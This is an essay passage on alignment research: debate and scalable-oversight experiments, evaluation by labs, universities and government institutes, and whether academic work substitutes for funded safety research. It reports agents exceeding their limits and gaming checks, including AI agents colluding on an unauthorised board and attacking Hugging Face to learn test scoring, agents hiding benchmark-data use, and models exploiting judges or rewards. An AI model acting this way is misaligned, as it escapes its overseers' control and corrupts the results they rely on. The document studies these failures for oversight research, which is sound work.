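One of them, Irving, continued to work on the theory as he changed employers. In the original version, an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a manageable calculation is enough. All three were then at Google DeepMind. Irving later joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. There he co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a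 developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. He also co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical study of how much human effort debate requires.

### Three tests of debate

In the first experiments with people, debates of one or two turns didn't help judges answer hard reading questions, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly by Anthropic staff, tested a simpler kind of help and found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did much better on difficult questions than either the model or the people alone.

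Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then got debate to work with human debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories and came from a reading test called QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. For comparison, other sessions used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

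"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023) has seven authors. All of them listed New York University (NYU) as an affiliation, and two also listed a company, Cohere or Anthropic. Most of the debaters and judges in the experiments were undergraduates on NYU's debate team. The human debaters stood in for future AI systems that argue better than the models of 2023. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer.

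Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. The team came from University College London, Anthropic, MATS and three other organisations.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
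|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing between two answers would give 50%, and the judges' initial estimates were close to that. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters for training because a system trained to win approval will become more persuasive whether or not it is honest.

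Both studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge the right quotations. Kenton and colleagues, who all listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, tested this using AI judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

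When only the debaters could read the article, all but the weakest judge answered more accurately after a debate than unaided. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. In the other tasks, debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over asking the judge directly. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better as a judge with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from the logic task in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen wrongly as judge. In 11 of them it had made a logical error, often missing a flaw that the losing debater had pointed out.

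The lab therefore produced the least favourable of the three results. Its experiment was also by far the largest, with about five million calls to language models, which are easier to afford for a company that owns most of those models.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They asked whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor that makes mistakes, rather than trying to help the supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

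They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the larger model's accuracy after training on the flawed labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF.

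All 12 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They pointed out that anyone can run this kind of experiment with any pair of models, and they released code for it. But their own experiments used unreleased models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The preference data came from OpenAI's work on ChatGPT.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with other forms of oversight. All four authors were at MIT. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If *G* is the guard's rating at a particular game and *H* the opponent's, the guard's chance of winning is

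p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points lower at the game wins about 9% of the time. But a model's skill at a game doesn't necessarily rise at the same rate as its general ability. In debate, where the judge is the guard, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters, so a less capable judge was at less of a disadvantage.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one in turn. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. For a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which were finding hidden flaws in code, spotting the liar in the party game Mafia and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation.

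Debate did better by these figures, but it still failed almost half the time. The game also relied on the two debaters opposing each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Work on debate in 2026

By 2026, researchers outside the leading labs were running some of the most informative tests. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who wrote *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), mostly worked at universities and public research institutes in Argentina and Europe. They asked members of the public about unfamiliar science and technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that received consultancy instead of debate, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

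The group that saw debates started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The result is encouraging for debate but doesn't establish that it works better than consultancy. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

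Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem and a second model says whether it agrees. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, neither was true. Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to confirm the explanation, but others can easily test it.

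In all of these experiments, the researchers prompted existing models to argue. Irving and colleagues had proposed training models to win debates, which is harder. In 2024 Arnesen, Rein and Michael at NYU trained debaters against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study led by Zachary Kenton provided the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge instead.

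Governments now pay for some of this research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, with funding from Australia's industry department.

### Evaluation moves from universities to labs

The early landmarks in evaluation were question sets that anyone could use to test a model. One of the best known is TruthfulQA (2021), by Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit falsehoods that models learn by imitating people, such as common misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on this test. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Engels and colleagues at MIT later turned its questions into debates.

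In 2022, a large team at Stanford released HELM, which compared 30 language models under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, it measured qualities such as bias, toxicity and how well a model's confidence matched its results. Developers had previously chosen different tests for their own models, so the models were hard to compare. Stanford was a more credible evaluator than any of the companies because it had no commercial model in the comparison, but it still needed some of them to provide access to models that weren't public.

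Labs took on more of the work as the questions changed. Later in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used language models to write the tests and quickly produced 154 sets of questions. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. Michael and colleagues cite this as an early sign that training on human approval can encourage dishonest answers.

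In 2024 Google DeepMind published a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on its Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself without help, and its ability to reason about itself. DeepMind found no strong dangerous capabilities but found early warning signs.

A university can run many dangerous-capability evaluations on a released model, but it can't tell a company what the model can do before release, when the results could still change the company's decision. It may also have access only to the version that refuses dangerous requests, which makes it hard to know what the model could do if someone bypassed the refusals. Labs report much of their own testing in system cards, which is one reason these evaluations make up only 2% of the safety papers in the conference tracker.

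### METR and the government institutes

A company that tests its own model has a stake in the result, so evaluators outside both labs and universities have a role. The nonprofit METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, set up METR. The UK government created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023.

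METR mainly measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, but in 2026 it also investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents had broken into the platform in July while taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. To establish this, METR needed records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which only OpenAI could provide in full.

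AISI's work also depends on developers' cooperation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a trend that Lindsey at Anthropic also describes. The finding draws on tests of models before their release. University researchers could study the same question in public models, but they would get the answer later and for fewer models.

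### Why a split between universities and labs fails here

METR and AISI are neither universities nor companies, but studies that allow only two sectors have to assign them to one or the other. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* groups government institutes with academia, so it would count AISI's research as academic. A reader might then conclude that universities had been testing unreleased models, though few have been able to.

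Small organisations are easy to misclassify too. The 2026 study of critics lists two authors from Palaestra Research and one independent author. One of the three, Elasky, gave a Berkeley email address, so a program that falls back on email addresses, as Maganur and Kejriwal's does, might label the paper academic.

The larger problem is that many of these papers span more than one sector. Khan and colleagues' debate study has ten authors, four of whom listed only UCL. If authors with two affiliations count half towards each, UCL gets 40% of the credit, the companies (Anthropic and Speechmatics) get 35%, and the third sector (MATS, Redwood Research and FAR AI) gets 25%. A lead count credits the whole paper to UCL. An any-affiliation count gives full credit to all three sectors, which at least describes fairly who took part.

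As in interpretability, several researchers changed sectors. Samuel Bowman listed both NYU and Anthropic on the debate study of November 2023, but only Anthropic on the one from February 2024. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei all listed OpenAI on the original debate paper. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, while Christiano worked for the US government's AI safety institute and Irving for the British one. David Rein, who worked on debate at NYU, later led research on evaluation at METR.

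For evaluation, it is more useful to sort studies by the access they needed. Anyone could put TruthfulQA's questions to a public model. Carro and colleagues needed only a paid account to get Claude to debate. AISI needed models that the public couldn't yet use, and METR needed a company's internal records. Universities, nonprofits and companies can all do the first two kinds of study, but the other two require a developer's agreement, whoever does the research.

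### A study that needed a lab's own training runs

Some research needs more than a developer's agreement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how training affects the usefulness of a model's written reasoning for checking what the model is doing. The researchers studied the effects of the model's architecture, initial training on text, reinforcement learning, and training on data written by other models.

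To separate these effects at the scale of a leading model, researchers need models that differ in only one respect, along with versions saved at different stages of training. Companies normally release only the finished model. An outsider who tests two finished models can't tell which of the many differences in their training caused a difference in their reasoning. Only the companies that train such models, in practice OpenAI and a few competitors, have the intermediate versions, the training data and enough computing power to repeat parts of training with one thing changed.

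A university could run a similar experiment on small open models, some of which nonprofits have released with their intermediate versions for this purpose. But the university would have to guess whether the results hold for models trained with thousands of times as much computing power. AISI and METR have much the same problem, because access to a finished model before its release doesn't let them retrain it.

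Labs could let outsiders do part of this work by publishing more of their measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI has also published how these figures relate to the length of the tasks its models can do without writing out their reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading lab to do the same. A university group could then check whether OpenAI's findings apply to other developers' models, though it still couldn't change one part of the training and run it again.

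## Does academic work make funded alignment research unnecessary?

Universities publish a good deal of alignment-relevant research without any money from safety foundations. This is a reason for a foundation to spend its money on something else only if the academic work would exist without that money and would do the job of the research the foundation would have paid for. A government-funded study of biased hiring software meets the first condition, but it doesn't replace a study of whether models deceive their supervisors.

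### The argument from the size of academia

Gavin Leech argued for counting academic work in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). People often gave the small size of the field as a reason to join it. In 2017, for example, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Leech agreed that few people worked explicitly on the problem. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum, and Leech knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time. A review of research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

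These figures leave out people who work on related problems for other reasons. Some research on capabilities also makes today's systems safer, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe. Some research on today's systems should also help with far more advanced ones. Leech calls this the mid-term safety hypothesis, and the argument needs only a weak form of it, in which at least some of the work carries over. One example is TAMER, the 2009 system that learned from a person's approval.

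Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. If even a small part of their work helps with alignment, it could contribute about as much as all explicit safety research, and the problem would be less neglected than it looks. Leech expected the academic contribution to grow and thought it might eventually be much larger than the explicit one.

Leech didn't treat this as a reason to stop funding safety research. On whether the argument changed AI safety's priority, Leech answered "Probably not", because the field was still tiny compared with investment in capabilities and small for its importance. Leech also worried that declaring victory too early would discourage the investment the trend depended on.

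Leech groups researchers by their main aim, not by whether they work at a university or a company. The explicit group includes the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, but perhaps a third of its work took place at universities. The academic group includes only university researchers who are mainly trying to do something other than safety. Counts of affiliations therefore can't test the argument. For example, a professor who has studied misalignment for ten years is an academic in most of the counts described so far, but Leech would class them as an explicit safety researcher.

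### From 90,000 academics to 23

Leech estimates the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety.

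The following values are invented. If C = 0.8, CS = 0.1, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.2, then SR = 0.016 + 0.010 = 0.026. Out of 90,000 academics, 2.6% is 2,340. More than 60% of this work comes from capabilities research, whose authors may not think of it as safety work.

An hour of such work is probably worth less than an hour of research aimed directly at the problem, so the last step is to discount it. The table shows how many explicit safety researchers the 2,340 academics would equal, and what share of all safety work they would do if there were also 100 explicit researchers.

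| Discount | Equivalent explicit researchers | Academics' share of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 468 | 82% |
| 95% | 117 | 54% |
| 98% | 47 | 32% |
| 99% | 23 | 19% |

Leech used an 80% discount and considered it very high. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that it was too low, because explicit safety research accounted for about 70% of the work when weighted by value. If 100 explicit researchers did that 70%, the academics did as much as another 43 would have (100 × 0.3 / 0.7). Each of the 2,340 academics would then contribute 1.8% as much as an explicit researcher, a discount of just over 98%. With 400 explicit researchers, the discount would be 93%.

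Shlegeris thought the core problems of alignment probably need focused attention, so people with other aims will seldom solve them. He pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, and named two from the explicit side in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples that had come to mind, and that a measure of value, if anyone had one, would be better than a headcount. They disagreed less than the two discounts suggest, since Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right.

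Nobody has measured either discount, and better counts of papers wouldn't help much. Using ETO's estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety would lower the total from 2,340 to 1,800, while using the 8.3% share at the machine learning conferences in 2026 would raise it to about 2,900. Reducing SL from 0.2 to 0.02 would cut the 2,340 to 234, because SL multiplies both terms. If short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, as some researchers believe, SL is close to zero and the size of academia hardly matters.

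It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who sets SL low because academics aren't trying to solve the long-term problem, and then applies a 98% discount for the same reason, will get a total that is much too small.

Another objection was that almost any cause looks less neglected once related work is counted. One commenter on Leech's post compared AI safety to animal welfare, which nobody would call well covered merely because many academics study animals. This is a good answer to someone choosing between causes, but it is less useful to a foundation that has already chosen alignment and wants to know which projects would happen without its funding.

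The same commenter agreed that people outside the safety community would do more of the work in future, but thought that these people might be in industry and that academia might never get involved. Industry and academia have both become involved, as the growth in conference papers with no known tie to a safety organisation suggests.

### Is the academic work free?

Safety foundations already pay for some academic research. The acknowledgements of 120 conference papers, or about 5%, name Open Philanthropy, although some of that research might have gone ahead without the grants. Most of the other papers probably cost safety funders nothing. The Stanford team that developed DPO, for instance, relied on ordinary academic grants.

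A foundation can also end up paying for work that would have happened anyway. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post, calls for more academic research on the subject. One commenter on it suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), the university would spend the money on whatever its professors would have done anyway and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. A grant for a specific project by a specific professor is easier to judge, because the donor can compare it with projects elsewhere.

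*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), by a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that public interest in AI risk would bring in more traditional funders. Safety funders might then do better to support work unlike anything academia would cover. One reader concluded that safety funders should usually not fund projects that are likely to win ordinary academic grants. Another suggested employing someone to help alignment researchers apply for ordinary grants, which would be good value if one salary brought in several grants but wouldn't help projects that ordinary funders don't want.

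Grants that once covered a project may not cover it now, because the cost of AI research is rising. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, many times what a university pays a doctoral student. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower because it runs its own models, but a university would have to pay close to the list price. The figure may soon be out of date. The value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

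A university doesn't need to match this spending on every project, and many alignment experiments are still cheap. But even when a safety foundation doesn't have to pay a professor's salary, the professor may be unable to do much without a grant for computing. Such a grant can achieve a lot for its size because it doesn't have to cover the salary.

Much of the cheap work depends on open-weight models, which aren't far behind the best models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks models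 can complete.

These figures are a lower bound on how far outsiders are behind the labs because, as Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. If companies stopped releasing such models, some research that is now free would need a sponsor.

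### Is it a substitute?

Safety foundations and university departments often mean different things by "safety". Commenting on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one reader pointed out that governments and universities had funded safety research for years, including the University of York's work on safe autonomous systems and a US defence programme called Assured Autonomy. The commenter expected new academic money to go mostly to similar problems, such as stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs or preventing cars from hitting pedestrians. Research on aligning a fully autonomous system with everyone's interests would probably get little, in the commenter's view, because publishing in computer science venues requires a demonstration that something works or a theory that explains a known result.

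The conference papers fit this prediction fairly well, with hundreds on interpretability and adversarial robustness but only nine on control. Another commenter in the same discussion saw no reason academics couldn't do projects like those of Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind much of the early work on control. Academics could do such projects, but so far they have rarely published any at these conferences.

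If a safe system needs research on two subjects, a lot of work on one doesn't make up for a shortage on the other. Developers who have 20 ways to train a model to be honest, but no reliable test of whether it is honest, won't gain much from a 21st training method. The total amount of research in the field can therefore hide the most important gaps.

Academia is so large that it may still produce something important on a neglected subject. A third commenter on the 2023 post expected most academic safety research to be of little use for preventing extinction, but thought that 0.05% of it could be critical. If that were true of the 45,000 articles in ETO's broad count, about 22 would be critical. Somebody would still have to find them, and the commenter thought the safety community should organise the search. Few academic careers reward this work, so a foundation could reasonably pay for it.

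A common complaint is that academic work may come too late. One participant in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten. Leech acknowledged that the whole argument is extremely sensitive to how soon very advanced AI arrives. Even a good result is a poor substitute for an earlier one if it comes after companies have deployed the system it concerns. Research finished early may also go unused, as happened with the 2021 paper that applied sparse coding to transformers.

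Academics may be more useful once somebody has stated a problem precisely. Another argument in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety* was that the safety community should create the equivalent of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision researchers competed, and leave academics to solve it. An opponent replied that the problem of explaining a model's internal mechanisms had been well defined for at least two years, yet researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The counterargument was that two of the best-known ways of explaining predictions, SHAP and LIME, came from universities.

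SHAP and LIME are a weak counterexample because they estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, which they can do without looking inside the model. Probes are a better counterexample. They came from a university and detected harmful requests better than the labs' sparse autoencoders did, although a lab ran the experiment that showed this.

Limited access to companies' models is a harder problem for academic researchers to get around than speed or quality. Kimi's score shows that it is about as capable as a Claude model from three months earlier, but not how that Claude model behaves when it detects no monitoring. Outsiders also can't easily work out what in a model's training caused a problem. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. More academic work would do little to answer questions like these.

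### Counterfactual value

Together, the two tests help estimate a project's counterfactual value, which is roughly its value multiplied by the chance that nobody else would do it in time.

A foundation might be choosing between two projects of equal cost, a new variant of DPO worth 100 units and a test for a rare kind of deception worth 40. There is a 90% chance that somebody else would produce the DPO variant in time, but only a 25% chance for the test. The variant's counterfactual value is 100 × 0.1 = 10 and the test's is 40 × 0.75 = 30, so the foundation should fund the test, even though it is worth less than half as much.

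If the professor would have developed the DPO variant anyway, the foundation's grant isn't necessarily wasted. It frees other money, so its real effect depends on how the professor spends that money. The professor could spend it on another alignment project or on something unrelated, so the foundation has good reason to ask before making the grant.

A larger academia greatly reduces the chance that nobody else does a popular project, but only slightly reduces it for an unfashionable one. Suppose each of the 2,340 relevant academics in the earlier example independently has a one in 1,000 chance of taking up a popular project in time. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^2340, or about 10%. If the project is so unfashionable that each has only a one in 100,000 chance of taking it up, the chance that nobody does is 98%. Doubling the number of academics lowers the figure for the popular project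 from 10% to 1%, but for the unfashionable project only from 98% to 95%.

Academics follow funding, supervisors and each other when they choose research topics, so growth in the field goes disproportionately to subjects that are already popular. A large academic field is therefore a good reason not to fund another popular project, but funders can't rely on it to get unpopular ones done.

It is also hard to judge from the outside how likely another group was to make the same discovery independently. For sparse autoencoders, another group was likely to reach the last step, but it is much less certain that one would have done the earlier work behind it.

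### Companies as a substitute

Companies can replace foundation funding for some research better than universities can. A leading lab pays its own staff, has the newest models and doesn't need to wait for a grant. It will probably develop any method that makes its products more useful, but it has less reason to look for dangers that would embarrass it.

Secrecy also limits what others get from a company's work. If a lab has an 80% chance of finishing a project in time and a 50% chance of then publishing it, the public has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of getting the result. A foundation that wants other companies, governments and universities to have the result should therefore put the chance of their going without it at 60% instead of 20%, which triples the project's counterfactual value. If the foundation cares only about making that lab's own models safer, 20% is the right figure, because the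 lab can use an unpublished result.

The foundation seldom knows either probability. A lab may have finished a project a year ago, or dropped it, without announcing it. Asking the lab's researchers in private would often be the easiest way to avoid duplication, and some funders can do this through fellowship programmes whose mentors work at labs.

A lab can't provide an independent check on itself, however much it spends. When a company reports that a training method makes its models more honest, a university group can try the method on other models, use different tests and publish the results even if they embarrass the company. Labs sometimes publish unwelcome findings about their own methods, but readers can't tell how many they withhold.

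Ordinary academic incentives don't guarantee independent checks of companies' research. A replication is harder to publish than a new method, and one that finds nothing surprising does little for a student's career. Universities may also depend on money, data or access from the company they are checking, and some of their researchers work there part-time. Universities are therefore well placed to do independent checks, but may not do them without funding from someone other than the companies.

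### When AI agents do the research

All these arguments assume that people do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. Their affiliations are Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley, so this is a mixed industry and university paper.

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents started from a literature survey by four other agents. For up to 48 hours, they then proposed methods, wrote them up, trained the model on one GPU for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the scores to decide what to try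 next. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of a method's scores on three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that improved one and left the other unchanged would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by training for a single test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

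The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

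The contest favored the agents. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

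They also gave agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point, which didn't improve the results. But all the agents had access to a survey of published work, so this doesn't show that human research is useless to them. Academics may contribute more through published work that agents read than through the hours they spend on a problem themselves. A lab's unpublished findings can't help anyone else's agents.

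An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. With $1 million, a foundation could buy about 6,700 researcher hours or 250,000 agent hours, before paying for GPUs. The hours aren't equivalent, but a gap this large undermines any estimate that treats research as proportional to the number of researchers, including Leech's. Agents are also improving quickly. OpenAI estimated that its agents, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

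Universities can use this kind of automation too, since running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 and Chen and colleagues released their code. In another experiment, however, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could provide. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures.

If anyone can fix a measurable failure for a few thousand dollars, someone will probably do it without a grant, so funding that work adds little. The remaining work includes deciding what to measure and building the benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues leave to people, as well as research that no benchmark can score.

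*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns research of this kind, such as assessing whether the next system is safe overall. Even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage this work may produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a system.

Chen and colleagues could catch much of the misconduct in their own experiment because the rules were clear. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or hid their use of benchmark data. There are no such rules for checking an argument that a system is safe, and a thousand agents with the same blind spot will all miss the same flaw. Cheap agents therefore make people who can find such flaws more valuable, and a foundation can't tell how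 many of these people there are by counting academics or papers.
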